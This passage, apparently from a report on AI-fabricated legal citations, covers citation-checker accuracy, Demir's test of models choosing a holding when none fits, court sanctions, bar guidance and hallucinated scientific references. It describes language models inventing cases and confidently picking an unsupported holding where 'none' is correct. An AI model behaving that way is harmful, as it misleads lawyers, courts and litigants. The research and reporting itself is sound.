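| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 666 | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 253 | 28% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 94 | 110 | 46% |

If only one citation in 1,000 were fabricated, GPT-5 would raise 10 true alarms and about 255 false ones, so fewer than 4% of its alarms would be true.

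These figures don't count false alarms about cases that are in the database. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) describes a checker that rejected a genuine citation because the brief had "U.S. Dep't of Justice" where the database had "United States Department of Justice".

Checkers that also look for misquotations and misdescribed cases raise more false alarms. About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite contain an error, so even a citation flagged at random has about a one-in-four chance of containing one. If Claude Code performed equally well on 10,000 citations of which 1% contained an error of any kind, it would raise about 63 true alarms and 640 false ones. This estimate is rough because it counts each alarm as one citation.

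Whether this is acceptable depends on what the court does with a flagged citation. A law clerk using GPT-5 in the first example would have to look up 353 citations instead of 10,000. Automatic rejection would do serious harm. The study began with 323 briefs, so the simple lookup would have failed to find almost nine real cases per brief.

A court could combine the designs by asking for a copy only when its software cannot find a case. Filers would then submit copies for about 11% of the citations in the example, and a person would need to examine only those copies. Glynn proposed a similar approach for journals, in which editors would investigate only the sources that an author could not supply.

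### When no case supports the point

To detect misrepresented authority, a model must answer that a case does not support the claim when that is true. *Commit or Abstain* (Demir, 2026) tested in October whether models give this kind of answer. The test used 5,314 passages from US court opinions. Each passage cited a case, but Demir had removed the description of its holding (what the court decided), and models had to choose the right holding from a list. For 1,670 of the passages, he replaced the right holding in the list with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these".

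Six ordinary language models still picked a holding in 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (GPT-4o-mini) of those passages. Demir also tested four "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of these, Jev, wrongly picked a holding in 30% of the passages. But it answered "none" in 26% of the passages where the right holding was on the list, while every ordinary model did so in less than 8%.

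Using two models together reduced the errors. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone chose a wrong holding in 18.4% of passages in a held-out set. When Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model called pplx-decider agreed, the figure fell to 9.4%. However, unnecessary human review rose from 3.0% to 12.7% of passages. The second model added only about 1% to the cost, which a court could easily afford, but its clerks might not have time for the extra review.

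Demir's results probably understate how well a court's checker would perform. He used mostly cheap models at low reasoning settings, and they could not open the cited case. In the Princeton test, GPT-5 could open it and caught 83.2% of the misdescribed cases. Demir's experiment is more relevant to a lawyer who asks a chatbot to suggest a supporting case. If no such case exists, the model will often offer the closest one. The lawyer's link will work and the copy will be genuine, as with *Johnson* in *Ko v. Li*.

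Checking only that a cited authority exists leaves a serious gap, because the authority may not say what the lawyer claims. By October 19, 2026, Damien Charlotin's database listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, and in 933 of them someone had cited a real authority for something it did not say. Roberts and Walter both accept that their rules would not prevent this. Ontario's paragraph links help more than a link to the whole case, because a judge can compare one paragraph with the lawyer's claim in a minute or two.

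### Who can get at the cases

People representing themselves are the most likely to file invented cases and the least able to look them up. By November 2026 courts worldwide had issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material, most of them concerning such litigants, as Hicks noted. Roberts's model rule exempts them and so would leave out most of the problem, an objection eDiscovery Today had raised in March.

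Removing the exemption would be unfair if the only acceptable sources were expensive. Commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a single search, according to Liu and colleagues. Maulsby also worries about small law firms, because large ones have staff to add and check the links. Daniel Ho, a Stanford researcher, told Law360 that links could be a good idea, but links to paid databases make it hard for others to check the source. Roberts's rule accepts a Westlaw link even if the opponent has no subscription. Clearbrief has a similar problem with cases available only on Westlaw, and asks users to upload them.

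Free tools can do some of the checking. The Free Law Project, the non-profit behind CourtListener, has a Citation Lookup page where anyone can paste in one citation at a time and see the case. Developers can check a whole brief at once through a separate service that covers more than 18 million citations, and a court could use that service to build its own checker. People who use a chatbot for research can also connect it to CourtListener so that it searches real opinions.

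None of these tools can show that a case is still good law. Lawyers pay for citators, which record whether later courts have overturned a decision, and the Free Law Project is still building a free one.

Unpublished decisions, which courts do not select for the official law reports, are harder to find. Lawyers often cite them by a Westlaw or Lexis number, and most of the citations that the Princeton team could not find on CourtListener were of this kind. One was *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442. GPT-5 found no match on CourtListener, so it searched the web, eventually found another federal court's decision that cited the same case and number, and correctly accepted the citation. A self-represented litigant might not think of doing that, and it would not work for an unpublished case that no later court has cited.

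Canada has less of a problem because CanLII offers judgments from all Canadian courts for free, with generally complete coverage since 2001. An Ontario tribunal could reasonably tell a party in 2025 that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Ontario's criminal courts can also require links without making anyone use a paid database. As of May 2026, however, CanLII did not let AI agents search it, so free automated checkers could not use it.

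Liu and colleagues want US courts to publish all their opinions free of charge in an official format. This would reduce the false alarms and help with page numbers, which many free copies lack because commercial publishers added them. About a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. In the meantime, a US court that wanted to require links from everyone could accept a free copy wherever one exists, as Ontario's criminal courts do, and ask lawyers to supply the text of any case available only in a paid database.

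## Court sanctions and whether they deter

Few courts, if any, check citations when a document is filed, so they mostly rely on penalising people after someone notices a false one. The first penalties were mild. In June 2023, Judge Castel fined the *Mata* lawyers and their firm $5,000. A month later, in *Ex parte Lee*, a Texas appeals court received a brief citing nonexistent cases and decided not to demand an explanation or report the lawyer to the state bar. Since then courts have removed lawyers from cases, considered sending them to prison and ended their clients' appeals.

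### What courts have imposed

Dame Victoria Sharp, who heads the King's Bench Division of the High Court, gave the fullest English account of a court's options in *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* on June 6, 2025 (Sharp, 2025). She listed public criticism, costs orders, striking out the case, referral to a regulator, contempt proceedings and referral to the police. Contempt of court carries up to two years in prison. Deliberately putting false material before a court can also amount to perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison. Sharp knew of one barrister who had been imprisoned for 12 months over a fake authority, in a case that did not involve AI. She expected police referrals to be extremely rare, but thought that public criticism alone would seldom be enough.

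Frederick Ayinde sued Haringey council for failing to give him temporary housing. His barrister, Sarah Forey, who was still in training, cited five cases that do not exist. The reference for one of them belongs to a case about a charity's business rates. When the council's solicitor pointed this out, Ayinde's law centre sent a reply Forey had drafted, calling the mistakes "cosmetic errors". A High Court judge ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

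Forey denied using AI for legal research, though she later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising it. Sharp thought Forey had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and lied about it in a witness statement. Both would be contempt, but the court did not start proceedings because Forey was very junior, her supervisors might share the blame, her regulator was going to investigate, and a short contempt hearing could not easily settle the facts. Sharp warned other lawyers not to treat this leniency as a precedent.

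Seven weeks later, in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama decided that fines were not working. Lawyers from the firm Butler Snow, who represented a former head of Alabama's prisons, had filed two motions containing five false citations from ChatGPT. Manasco called reprimands and modest fines "insufficient deterrents" and wrote that a sanction must make this misuse of AI "unprofitable". She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also made them show her order to others, according to the ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers off case*. She reasoned partly that modest penalties have little effect when a client learns of the misconduct and keeps the lawyer anyway, as Alabama had done.

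In early 2026, the Fifth Circuit fined Heather Hersh $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* for a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements (Elrod, 2026). Hersh blamed inaccurate summaries from free legal websites, but the court checked those summaries and could not find the quotations. Elrod wrote that Hersh would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming.

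The Sixth Circuit found more than two dozen fake citations and factual misstatements in three appeals arising from a city fireworks show. On March 13, in *Whiting v. City of Athens* (Bush, 2026), it ordered two lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, to pay $15,000 each, along with their opponents' legal fees for all three appeals and double the usual court costs. Bush justified the $15,000 fines partly by the number of appeals and partly by arguing that smaller fines "have plainly been inadequate".

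The Alabama Supreme Court went further on April 24, in a family dispute over two trusts. Perry Hall, the lawyer for the losing side, had filed two briefs full of nonexistent and misquoted cases. In *Laurie Ibach and Mark Stewart v. Bruce Stewart* (McCool, 2026), the court dismissed his clients' appeal and ordered Hall to pay $17,200, the opposing lawyer's estimate of the cost of dealing with the false citations. It also barred him from filing anything more there unless another lawyer signs it too.

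| Case | Payment | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata*, June 2023 | $5,000, shared by two lawyers and their firm | Letters to the client and the judges falsely named |
| *Ayinde*, 2025 | £2,000 each from the barrister and the law centre | Referral of the barrister and a solicitor to their regulators |
| *Johnson v. Dunn*, July 2025 | None | Reprimand, removal from the case, referral to the bar |
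| *Fletcher*, February 2026 | $2,500 | None |
| *Whiting*, March 2026 | $15,000 from each lawyer, plus legal fees and double costs | Referral to the chief judge for possible discipline |
| *Ibach*, April 2026 | $17,200 and double costs | Dismissal of the appeal, co-signing requirement, referral to the bar |

Sanctions have not become steadily harsher, and lawyers cannot easily predict the penalty for a false citation. In December 2025 a Mississippi lawyer had to pay more than $20,000 and take a course on AI hallucinations (Bloomberg Law, *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000, Take CLE for AI Missteps*, 2025). Five months later a federal judge in Maine imposed no fine and told a lawyer to take a course and set up checking procedures at her firm (Bloomberg Law, *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge*, 2026).

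### When not checking pays

Manasco's word "unprofitable" implies a calculation. A lawyer who cared only about money would skip the checking if

value of the time saved > *q* × *d* × *F*

Here *q* is the chance that an unchecked document contains a fabricated citation, *d* is the chance that someone notices it and the court imposes a penalty, and *F* is the size of the penalty.

Suppose a lawyer needs two hours to check the ten citations in a brief and could otherwise bill that time at $300 an hour. Skipping the check saves $600. GPT-5.1 fabricated 6.57% of its citations in the test by Liu and colleagues. At that rate, if errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten is fake is 1 − 0.9343¹⁰, or about 49%. The table rounds this to 50% and uses three actual fines.

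| Fine | Expected penalty if courts catch 10% of the documents with fakes | If they catch 50% | If they catch all |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (Amarsingh, Tenth Circuit) | $50 | $250 | $500 |
| $2,500 (*Fletcher*) | $125 | $625 | $1,250 |
| $15,000 (*Whiting*) | $750 | $3,750 | $7,500 |

A $1,000 fine would not make checking worthwhile even if courts caught every fake, because a lawyer would save $600 by not checking and lose an average of $500 in fines. A $2,500 fine is enough if courts catch at least 48% of the documents containing fakes, and a $15,000 fine is enough if they catch at least 8%.

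Raising the detection rate from 10% to 50% increases the expected penalty as much as raising the fine from $2,500 to $12,500. But with the higher fine alone, nine in ten bad filings would still go unnoticed, and judges might rely on them. Better detection would protect the other side and the court even if it deterred nobody. It would also spread the punishment more fairly, since many lawyers would pay a modest sum instead of an unlucky few paying a large one.

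Nobody knows the detection rate. Matthew Lee, a barrister who keeps a register of suspected and confirmed AI errors in UK courts, thinks his cases may be a small share of the total because many lower-court decisions are unpublished, the Ukrainian outlet Zakon i Biznes reported in *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026).

The fine is also only part of the penalty. Ropes & Gray describe an order requiring a lawyer to file a copy of it in all his active cases and in any new ones for the next 12 months. If this publicity cost a lawyer $50,000 in lost work, the expected penalty for an error like Hersh's would be $2,625 even at a 10% detection rate, more than four times the value of the time saved. On these figures, nearly every lawyer should already be checking.

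Lawyers who don't check may therefore be underestimating the risk. Someone who believes that only one unchecked document in 1,000 contains a fake would put the expected cost of a $15,000 fine at $7.50, even with a 50% chance of detection. Tripling the fine would raise that to $22.50, still far below $600. Larger fines do little to deter people who trust the software, unless those people also learn from news of the fines how often it is wrong.

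### Lawyers who repeated the error

Lawyers who cite more fake cases after being caught are a good test of the deterrence model. They know that their opponent and the judge are now looking, so the chance of detection, *d*, is close to 100%, and a calculating lawyer would check everything.

Hall filed more false citations in *Ibach* after his opponent's brief had listed those in his first brief. In a footnote to his reply, he admitted misquoting two articles, blamed his first use of an AI research tool and promised, "The mistake will not recur." The next sentence ended with a list of authorities, and the second and third cases in it do not exist. Justice Greg Cook found it hard to imagine how this could have happened unless Hall had used AI to write the apology.

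Something similar happened in a California case, *Lacey v. State Farm*, in May 2025. Sharp recounts in an appendix to *Ayinde* that after the judge pointed out two false citations, the lawyers corrected those two and refiled the brief with at least half a dozen other AI errors. The lawyers seem to have treated the two citations as isolated slips, although the citations were good evidence that the rest of the research was unreliable.

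Sharp used similar reasoning in a second case, decided together with *Ayinde*. A solicitor, Abid Hussain, had relied on legal research that his client had done with AI. The court found 45 citations in the papers, 18 of them to nonexistent cases. One of the fakes was supposedly a decision by Mrs Justice Dias, the judge who received the papers. Sharp concluded that Hussain had not known the cases were fake, because a deliberate attempt to deceive the judge in this way "was always going to fail".

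Over-trust in AI does not explain every false citation. Irion and Egli were appealing against earlier sanctions when they filed their false citations in *Whiting*. In August 2025, while they were still writing briefs, a federal trial court suspended Irion for five years for lying to it. When the Sixth Circuit asked how they had checked their citations, they refused to answer and called its order void. A larger fine seems unlikely to deter lawyers who defy a court so openly, but suspension at least stops them from filing more briefs in the court that imposes it.

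Hersh's case is harder to classify. In June 2025 a Texas magistrate judge found that she had acted recklessly in another case, but did not fine her because he trusted that she had learned to be diligent and candid. She filed the *Fletcher* brief about three months later. She may not have known that quotations in it were false, since Elrod accepted that she learned of the errors from the court. But she then gave misleading answers about where the false quotations came from.

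Lawyers do seem to weigh the consequences once a judge starts asking questions. In May 2026 a federal judge in Birmingham, Alabama, barred a lawyer from practising in the district for misusing AI and destroying the evidence, according to Law360's *Lawyer Suspended; Court ‘Deeply Troubled’ By Conduct In Wake Of AI Questions* (2026). Heavier penalties for the original mistake give lawyers more reason to hide it. Courts can offset this by punishing a cover-up much more severely than a prompt admission, which is roughly what Elrod did.

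The Birmingham judge sits in the same district as Manasco, whose order ten months earlier was meant to deter such conduct. In March, the court in *State National v. Dimon Treadwell* (2026) recorded that another lawyer in the district had admitted a "lack of diligence" over invented quotations from ChatGPT and a second AI tool. These two later cases show that some lawyers in the district either had not heard of Manasco's order or did not think it applied to them. The order may still have had some effect, because nobody knows how many cases there would have been without it.

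A fine may deter a careless lawyer who understands the risk, but one who trusts the software needs training or a colleague who checks the work. Both the Maine order and Hall's co-signing requirement provide for this. Sharp found that guidance alone was not enough, and warned heads of chambers and managing partners that in future cases the court would ask what they had done to make sure their lawyers complied. Holding leaders responsible seems more promising than raising fines again, because a firm can require checks from lawyers who don't believe they need them.

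### The Crown Prosecution Service

Sharp's warning did not prevent a mistake by a senior state prosecutor. On April 21, 2026, Ravinder Dhillon of the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, decided to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11. Her written reasons cited *R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529, a case that does not exist, three times. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) reports that a more senior prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The boy's lawyers discovered that the case did not exist only after the CPS sent them the document on October 7.

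Dhillon said she had meant a real case from 15 years earlier. On October 29 two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error had not affected the outcome. The *Guardian* understood that the citation came from an AI-written answer in an internet search.

If so, this looks much more like over-trust than a calculated risk. Dhillon could not bill any hours she saved to another client, and she had to expect the boy's lawyers to read her reasons closely if they ever received them. Someone who types a question into a search engine may not realise that the answer comes from generative AI, and if they don't, a fine for misusing AI has little effect on them.

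When Dhillon made her error, the CPS already had rules requiring a person to check AI output, and it had already had a warning. In February it admitted that one of its lawyers had cited nonexistent decisions in an extradition case, according to Zakon i Biznes. LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026) described two fake cases in CPS submissions to the High Court, probably in the same matter. Rose's *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (2026) therefore treated Dhillon's error as a repeat by the organisation, although different lawyers may have been responsible. The CPS then reminded its staff to take case law only from reliable legal sources. A reminder takes little effort, but a compulsory lookup when a second prosecutor approved Dhillon's decision would probably have exposed the false citation.

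### Clients and people without lawyers

Some penalties fall on people who did nothing wrong. Hall's clients lost their appeal because of his briefs, and the court refused to let their other lawyer file new ones. Justice Will Sellers objected that a lawyer is the client's agent and that these clients had surely never authorised fake citations. Cook agreed to the dismissal because Hall had repeated the error after apologising, but thought dismissal should be one of the last penalties a court considers. The dismissal probably made little difference here, since Sellers would have ruled against the clients anyway. In *Whiting* the Sixth Circuit did not penalise the client because it had no evidence that he had taken part. Manasco also let the prison official's side file corrected motions.

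Self-represented litigants account for most of the AI errors in English courts in 2026, often in employment tribunals, according to a *Guardian* report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). Sanctions deter them poorly because they have no licence or professional reputation to lose, and checking takes them longer. In a 2023 English tax case, Mrs Harber submitted nine fake decisions that she said had come from a friend in a solicitor's office. She had not known that free websites publish real decisions.

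English judges have also found it difficult to establish what such litigants knew. In *Olsen v Finansiel Stabilitet* (2025), two litigants without a lawyer relied on a fake Court of Appeal case. Mr Justice Kerr decided "somewhat reluctantly" not to begin contempt proceedings, because he doubted that a judge could be sure they had known it was fake. Contempt requires knowledge that the material is false, or at least the lack of an honest belief that it is true, so negligence is not enough.

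American courts have sometimes been tougher. In 2024 a Missouri appeals court dismissed an appeal because the litigant's brief contained multiple fake citations. For someone without a lawyer, dismissal can be a far heavier penalty than $2,500 is for a law firm. It would be fairer to separate compensation from punishment. An opponent wastes the same time on a fake case whoever cites it, so there is a good argument for making any litigant pay that cost, with some allowance for people who cannot afford it. In *Ferris v. Amazon* (2025), a federal court in Mississippi ordered a self-represented litigant to pay what Amazon had spent responding to his fabricated citations.

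Punishment should depend more on what the person knew or should have known. Some people who represent themselves know the law well. In *Bandla v Solicitors Regulation Authority* (2025), a former solicitor challenging the loss of his licence cited 25 nonexistent cases and never withdrew them, even after the regulator pointed them out. Mr Justice Fordham struck out his grounds of appeal, partly because a former solicitor had put the cases forward.

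## Guidance and discipline from bar associations and other regulators

The judges in *Ayinde*, *Johnson* and *Ibach* referred lawyers to their professional regulators. A court controls only its own cases, but a regulator can set duties for all of a lawyer's work, including the contracts, advice and bills that no judge sees, and can take away the lawyer's licence.

Regulators can act before anything goes wrong. Florida has required its lawyers to take three hours of technology training every three years since 2017, while the courts in Mississippi and Maine ordered training only for lawyers who had already misused AI. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) licenses law firms as well as individual solicitors, so it can examine how a firm works before it opens. In 2025 it authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to recover small debts, after asking how it would manage hallucinations. The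 firm's system cannot propose case law.

### ABA Formal Opinion 512, duty by duty

The American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512, its first ethics opinion on generative AI, on July 29, 2024, 13 months after Castel's decision in *Mata*. State regulators often consult ABA opinions when interpreting their own rules, but do not have to. Opinion 512 covers six main duties.

The duty of competence requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what their particular tool can and cannot do, but they don't have to become AI experts. How much of the tool's work they need to check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool by reading a sample of contracts may need to check less of its work on the rest. Sampling is a poor way to check a brief, because one invented case is enough for a sanction.

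The duty of confidentiality limits what lawyers may enter into an AI tool. If the tool learns from its users' inputs, lawyers need the client's informed consent before entering information about the case, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. The opinion also warns that a tool used only inside one firm can pass information between teams that must keep their clients' affairs separate. A few judges, including Vaden at the Court of International Trade, have addressed confidentiality, but most court orders on AI do not mention it.

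Under the duty of communication, lawyers must tell clients about their use of AI if the client asks or if the output will influence an important decision, such as whether a case is worth pursuing. This avoids one weakness of disclosure to courts, because a client who learns that AI assessed the case can ask for a second opinion.

The section on candour overlaps most with court rules. Lawyers must check AI output before filing it and correct false citations, misstatements of law and misleading arguments. They must also look for binding authority that the AI left out, which checking the brief's existing citations would not reveal.

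The duty to supervise requires managers to set clear policies on AI and to train lawyers and assistants. Court rules on AI mostly apply to the person who signs the document. Dame Victoria Sharp's warning to heads of chambers and managing partners in *Ayinde* came close to a supervision rule, but she gave it in a judgment about past failures.

Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they actually spend. A lawyer who spends 15 minutes giving instructions to an AI tool can bill for those 15 minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft. Lawyers generally cannot charge for learning to use a tool they will use for many clients. A flat fee may become unreasonable if AI does most of the work.

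The fee rule also affects whether lawyers check citations. A lawyer who bills by the hour is paid for the time spent checking, provided the client accepts the bill, while a lawyer on a flat fee gives up other paid work to do it. Firms that move to flat fees because AI has made drafting faster will therefore have more reason to skip the checks.

Courts' AI orders don't seem to address fees or communication with clients. Judges write these orders to protect the court, and overcharging clients for work done with AI is not their immediate concern.

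State and local bars have since gone into more detail. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which runs to 96 pages and was approved on October 31, covers AI that records client conversations and the use of AI to solicit business. It also tells lawyers not to bill for time that AI saved them, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*. In August a committee of the New York City Bar Association called for a national framework within the Model Rules, Law360 reported in *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. Unlike an opinion, a change to the Model Rules would give states a text to adopt as binding law.

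The Florida Bar published its first opinion on generative AI in January 2024 and is now considering AI agents, which pursue a goal with limited human supervision. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) reported on December 3 that a draft opinion would say agents should never negotiate claims or take depositions (questioning witnesses under oath before trial). Under the draft, lawyers should also tell clients when they are communicating with a program, and warn them that their own chats with an outside AI service may not be privileged, so an opponent could obtain them. A committee was due to vote the following week, with a final vote likely in the spring.

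No scandal as famous as *Mata* seems to have prompted the guidance on fees or agents. This counts against the prediction that rules made after an incident will address only its visible features. Bar associations probably learn of such problems earlier because they also answer members' questions about everyday practice.

### California's proposed change to its candour rule

On August 22, 2025, the California Supreme Court told the State Bar of California, which licenses and disciplines the state's lawyers, to consider moving principles from its AI guidance into the Rules of Professional Conduct. It also asked for more guidance on AI agents. The State Bar's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would add or change comments on six rules, including the rule on candour.

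The new comment on candour would require lawyers to verify every authority before submitting it to a court or other tribunal, and to ensure that none is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context". The duty would apply whether or not they used AI.

The comment would also support the disputed view that an unwitting false citation breaches the duty of candour, because it treats verification as part of that duty. Grossman, Grimm and Brown took a similar position in 2023. But the rule itself forbids "knowingly" making a false statement of law, and under California's rules comments guide interpretation and are not a basis for discipline. A careless lawyer could therefore still argue that the false citation broke no rule on candour, though a charge of incompetence might succeed.

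The committee in charge did not change this comment when it revised the package on June 12, 2026, but changed others. The first version would have made lawyers verify any AI output they used, according to LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). Under the June version, lawyers would use professional judgment about inputs and outputs, and would have to verify authorities cited to clients and others. The revision also raised the threshold for a confidentiality violation, as Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026) noted. Putting client information into an AI tool would count as revealing it only if doing so created a substantial risk of misuse.

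The proposal was still not in force in early December 2026. Two rounds of public comment had closed, on May 4 and August 6, and the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page listed a further round ending on January 12, 2027. Any change then needs the state supreme court's approval. The bar updated its guidance more quickly. In May 2026, nine months after the court's letter, its trustees approved a version that covers agents, according to the State Bar of California's *Agenda Item 6.3*.

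The California legislature has moved ahead of the state bar. Carolino (2026), in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use*, reported in October that the governor had signed Senate Bill 574, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It forbids lawyers to file a paper containing any citation they have not personally verified. The law firm Holland & Knight reads this as covering citations from an associate, a paralegal or an old brief as well as from AI. A California lawyer who leaves the checking to a paralegal would then break the law, although the federal court in western North Carolina allows firms to do this.

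The statute also requires lawyers to keep confidential and other nonpublic information out of generative AI systems. The bar's proposal includes an exception for low-risk tools, but Carolino describes no such exception in the statute. Holland & Knight thinks the provision may rule out some consumer chatbots. Lawyers may soon have to follow a statute and professional rules that set different limits on entering confidential information into AI tools.

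### The English regulators

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) published a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), on August 17. It covers firms as well as individuals. Today's Family Lawyer quotes its central principle, that people "remain responsible for the work they produce" whether or not they use AI. The SRA takes such notices into account when it regulates, so a solicitor who ignores one is in a weaker position if something goes wrong.

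The notice followed 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026. Global Legal Post's *SRA issues AI hallucination warning after 42 reports of potential misuse* mentions that the large firm Pinsent Masons had reported itself over misleading letters to a court. According to the Law Gazette, several investigations into supervision and confidentiality, as well as inaccurate citations, were still open in August.

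In one case under investigation, these problems occurred together. Tahir Mohammed, an immigration solicitor, drafted an application that cited nonexistent or irrelevant cases. He reported himself to the SRA and admitted pasting emails that explained Home Office decisions into ChatGPT to "improve" them, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Solicitors under probe after false citations* (2026). If the citations had been sound, probably nobody outside his firm would have learned about the emails. Courts find confidentiality breaches mainly by accident, whereas a regulator can inspect a firm's files.

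The Law Society, which represents solicitors but does not regulate them, took the same position on responsibility in October, according to Law360's *Lawyers Can't Shift Blame For AI Errors, Law Society Warns*. The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, has relied mainly on the duties already in its handbook. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, published non-binding guidance on generative AI in January 2024 and updated it in November 2025. Most barristers are self-employed, so the regulator has no employer to hold responsible for their checks.

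### How long discipline takes

Few disciplinary cases about AI errors seem to have reached a public conclusion. Three that did were in different countries and had very different outcomes.

| Lawyer | Misconduct | Outcome | Time from filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zachariah Crabill, Colorado | Cited ChatGPT's invented cases in May 2023, then blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day in November 2023, with all but 90 days stayed | About 6 months |
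| Unnamed solicitor, Victoria, Australia | Gave a family court a list of nonexistent cases in July 2024 | Loss of the right to run a practice or hold clients' money, and two years of supervised work, from August 2025 | 13 months |
| Abhishek Kumar, England | Used false AI quotations and citations in his own disciplinary case in 2026 | Loss of the right to practise, reported in September 2026 | Under 9 months |

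Judge Castel took less than four months to penalise the *Mata* lawyers. Disciplinary bodies are usually slower because they start after the court has finished and must do their own investigation. They can act quickly when the need seems urgent, as the Nebraska Supreme Court did when it temporarily suspended Greg Lake less than a month after referring him.

Kumar's case was the first about AI hallucinations before England's Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, but it is a poor guide to the penalty for an ordinary first mistake. Rose (2026), in *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT*, explains that Kumar was already facing charges because he had been convicted of employing a client who had no right to work in Britain. The SRA's lawyer then found false quotations and citations in his written defence. Kumar admitted in his reply that he had used AI, but he had drafted the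 reply with AI too, and it contained more false material.

Kumar told the tribunal that he "simply did not have the expertise to verify the AI output". He also argued that *Ayinde* did not directly apply to him because he was a registered foreign lawyer, not a solicitor. The tribunal rejected that argument because anyone it regulates has to meet professional standards. It would have struck him off for either the conviction or the AI errors alone.

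In Australia, the Victorian regulator required the solicitor to work as a supervised employee, with reports every three months. For a lawyer who trusted the software, this is more suitable than a fine. Only a body that controls licences can easily impose such a condition on all of a lawyer's work.

Regulators may not treat invented citations as a minor lapse. In July 2026 a judge of California's State Bar Court explained why she had refused to send one lawyer's case to an alternative discipline programme. She doubted there could be any grounds for doing so, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Doubts AI Citation Case Fits Diversion Program*. Lawyers should fear losing their licence more than a $2,500 fine, but so few cases have been completed that most lawyers have little idea how likely they are to lose it.

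### Tax advisers, accountants and consultants

The US Internal Revenue Service's Office of Professional Responsibility disciplines the lawyers, accountants and other licensed advisers who represent taxpayers. It enforces Treasury regulations known as Circular 230, which require these advisers to exercise due diligence over the accuracy of anything they submit to the IRS. The office can seek a reprimand, a fine, suspension or disbarment from tax practice. Its guidelines on AI can explain how existing duties apply, but adding new duties requires changing the regulations.

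The circular presumes that advisers were diligent if they relied on another person's work and took reasonable care in hiring, training, supervising and evaluating that person. A chatbot isn't a person, so advisers who relied on one probably cannot claim the presumption and would have to show what checks they made. Confidentiality is also a more serious matter for tax preparers than for most lawyers, because a preparer who knowingly or recklessly discloses a client's return information without permission can go to prison for up to a year.

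The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, can expel members, but state boards control their licences. The AICPA's code of conduct requires due care. Before accountants give confidential client information to an outside service provider, they need either a contract that protects it or the client's consent. These provisions can apply to an AI company even though they don't mention AI, much as Rule 11 applies to a brief written with ChatGPT.

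In June 2025 the UK's Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, published guidance on AI in audits and a review of how the six largest firms approve automated tools. The review found that the firms were not formally measuring how the tools affected audit quality. Courts have not asked law firms whether they measure how such tools affect their own work. The guidance added no binding requirements, but the council inspects a sample of audits every year, so it can discover errors that no client or opponent has complained about.

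Management consultants have no licensing body, so their clients have to protect themselves through contracts. In July 2025 an Australian government department published a report on the welfare compliance system, which Deloitte had written under a contract worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited publications that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed its use of a GPT-4o system, and refunded the last instalment of its fee.

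The Australian government then turned to contract rules on consultants' use of AI. A client can make such terms as strict as it likes and withhold payment if the consultant breaks them. But a contract binds only its parties, and a firm that loses one client can keep working for others. The department had also published the Deloitte report without noticing the false references, so a client still needs someone to check the work.

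### Fabricated references in scientific papers

Nobody has a reliable count of the fabricated citations that lawyers file. Scientific publishing has better figures because researchers can download millions of papers and search large indexes for the works those papers cite. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Three of their four collections are of preprints, which authors post before peer review, and the fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical articles.

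Zhao and colleagues searched two large indexes for the title of each cited work and found 95.1% of them. They used a language model to remove references to non-academic sources, such as news articles, and to clean up badly extracted titles. They then looked for the rest on Google Scholar. Some real references still had no match, but the share of references without a match was stable until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The researchers treated that earlier share as ordinary error and counted only the increase above it as hallucination.

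| Collection | Main subjects | Estimated share of references hallucinated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 0.27% | 8,140 |

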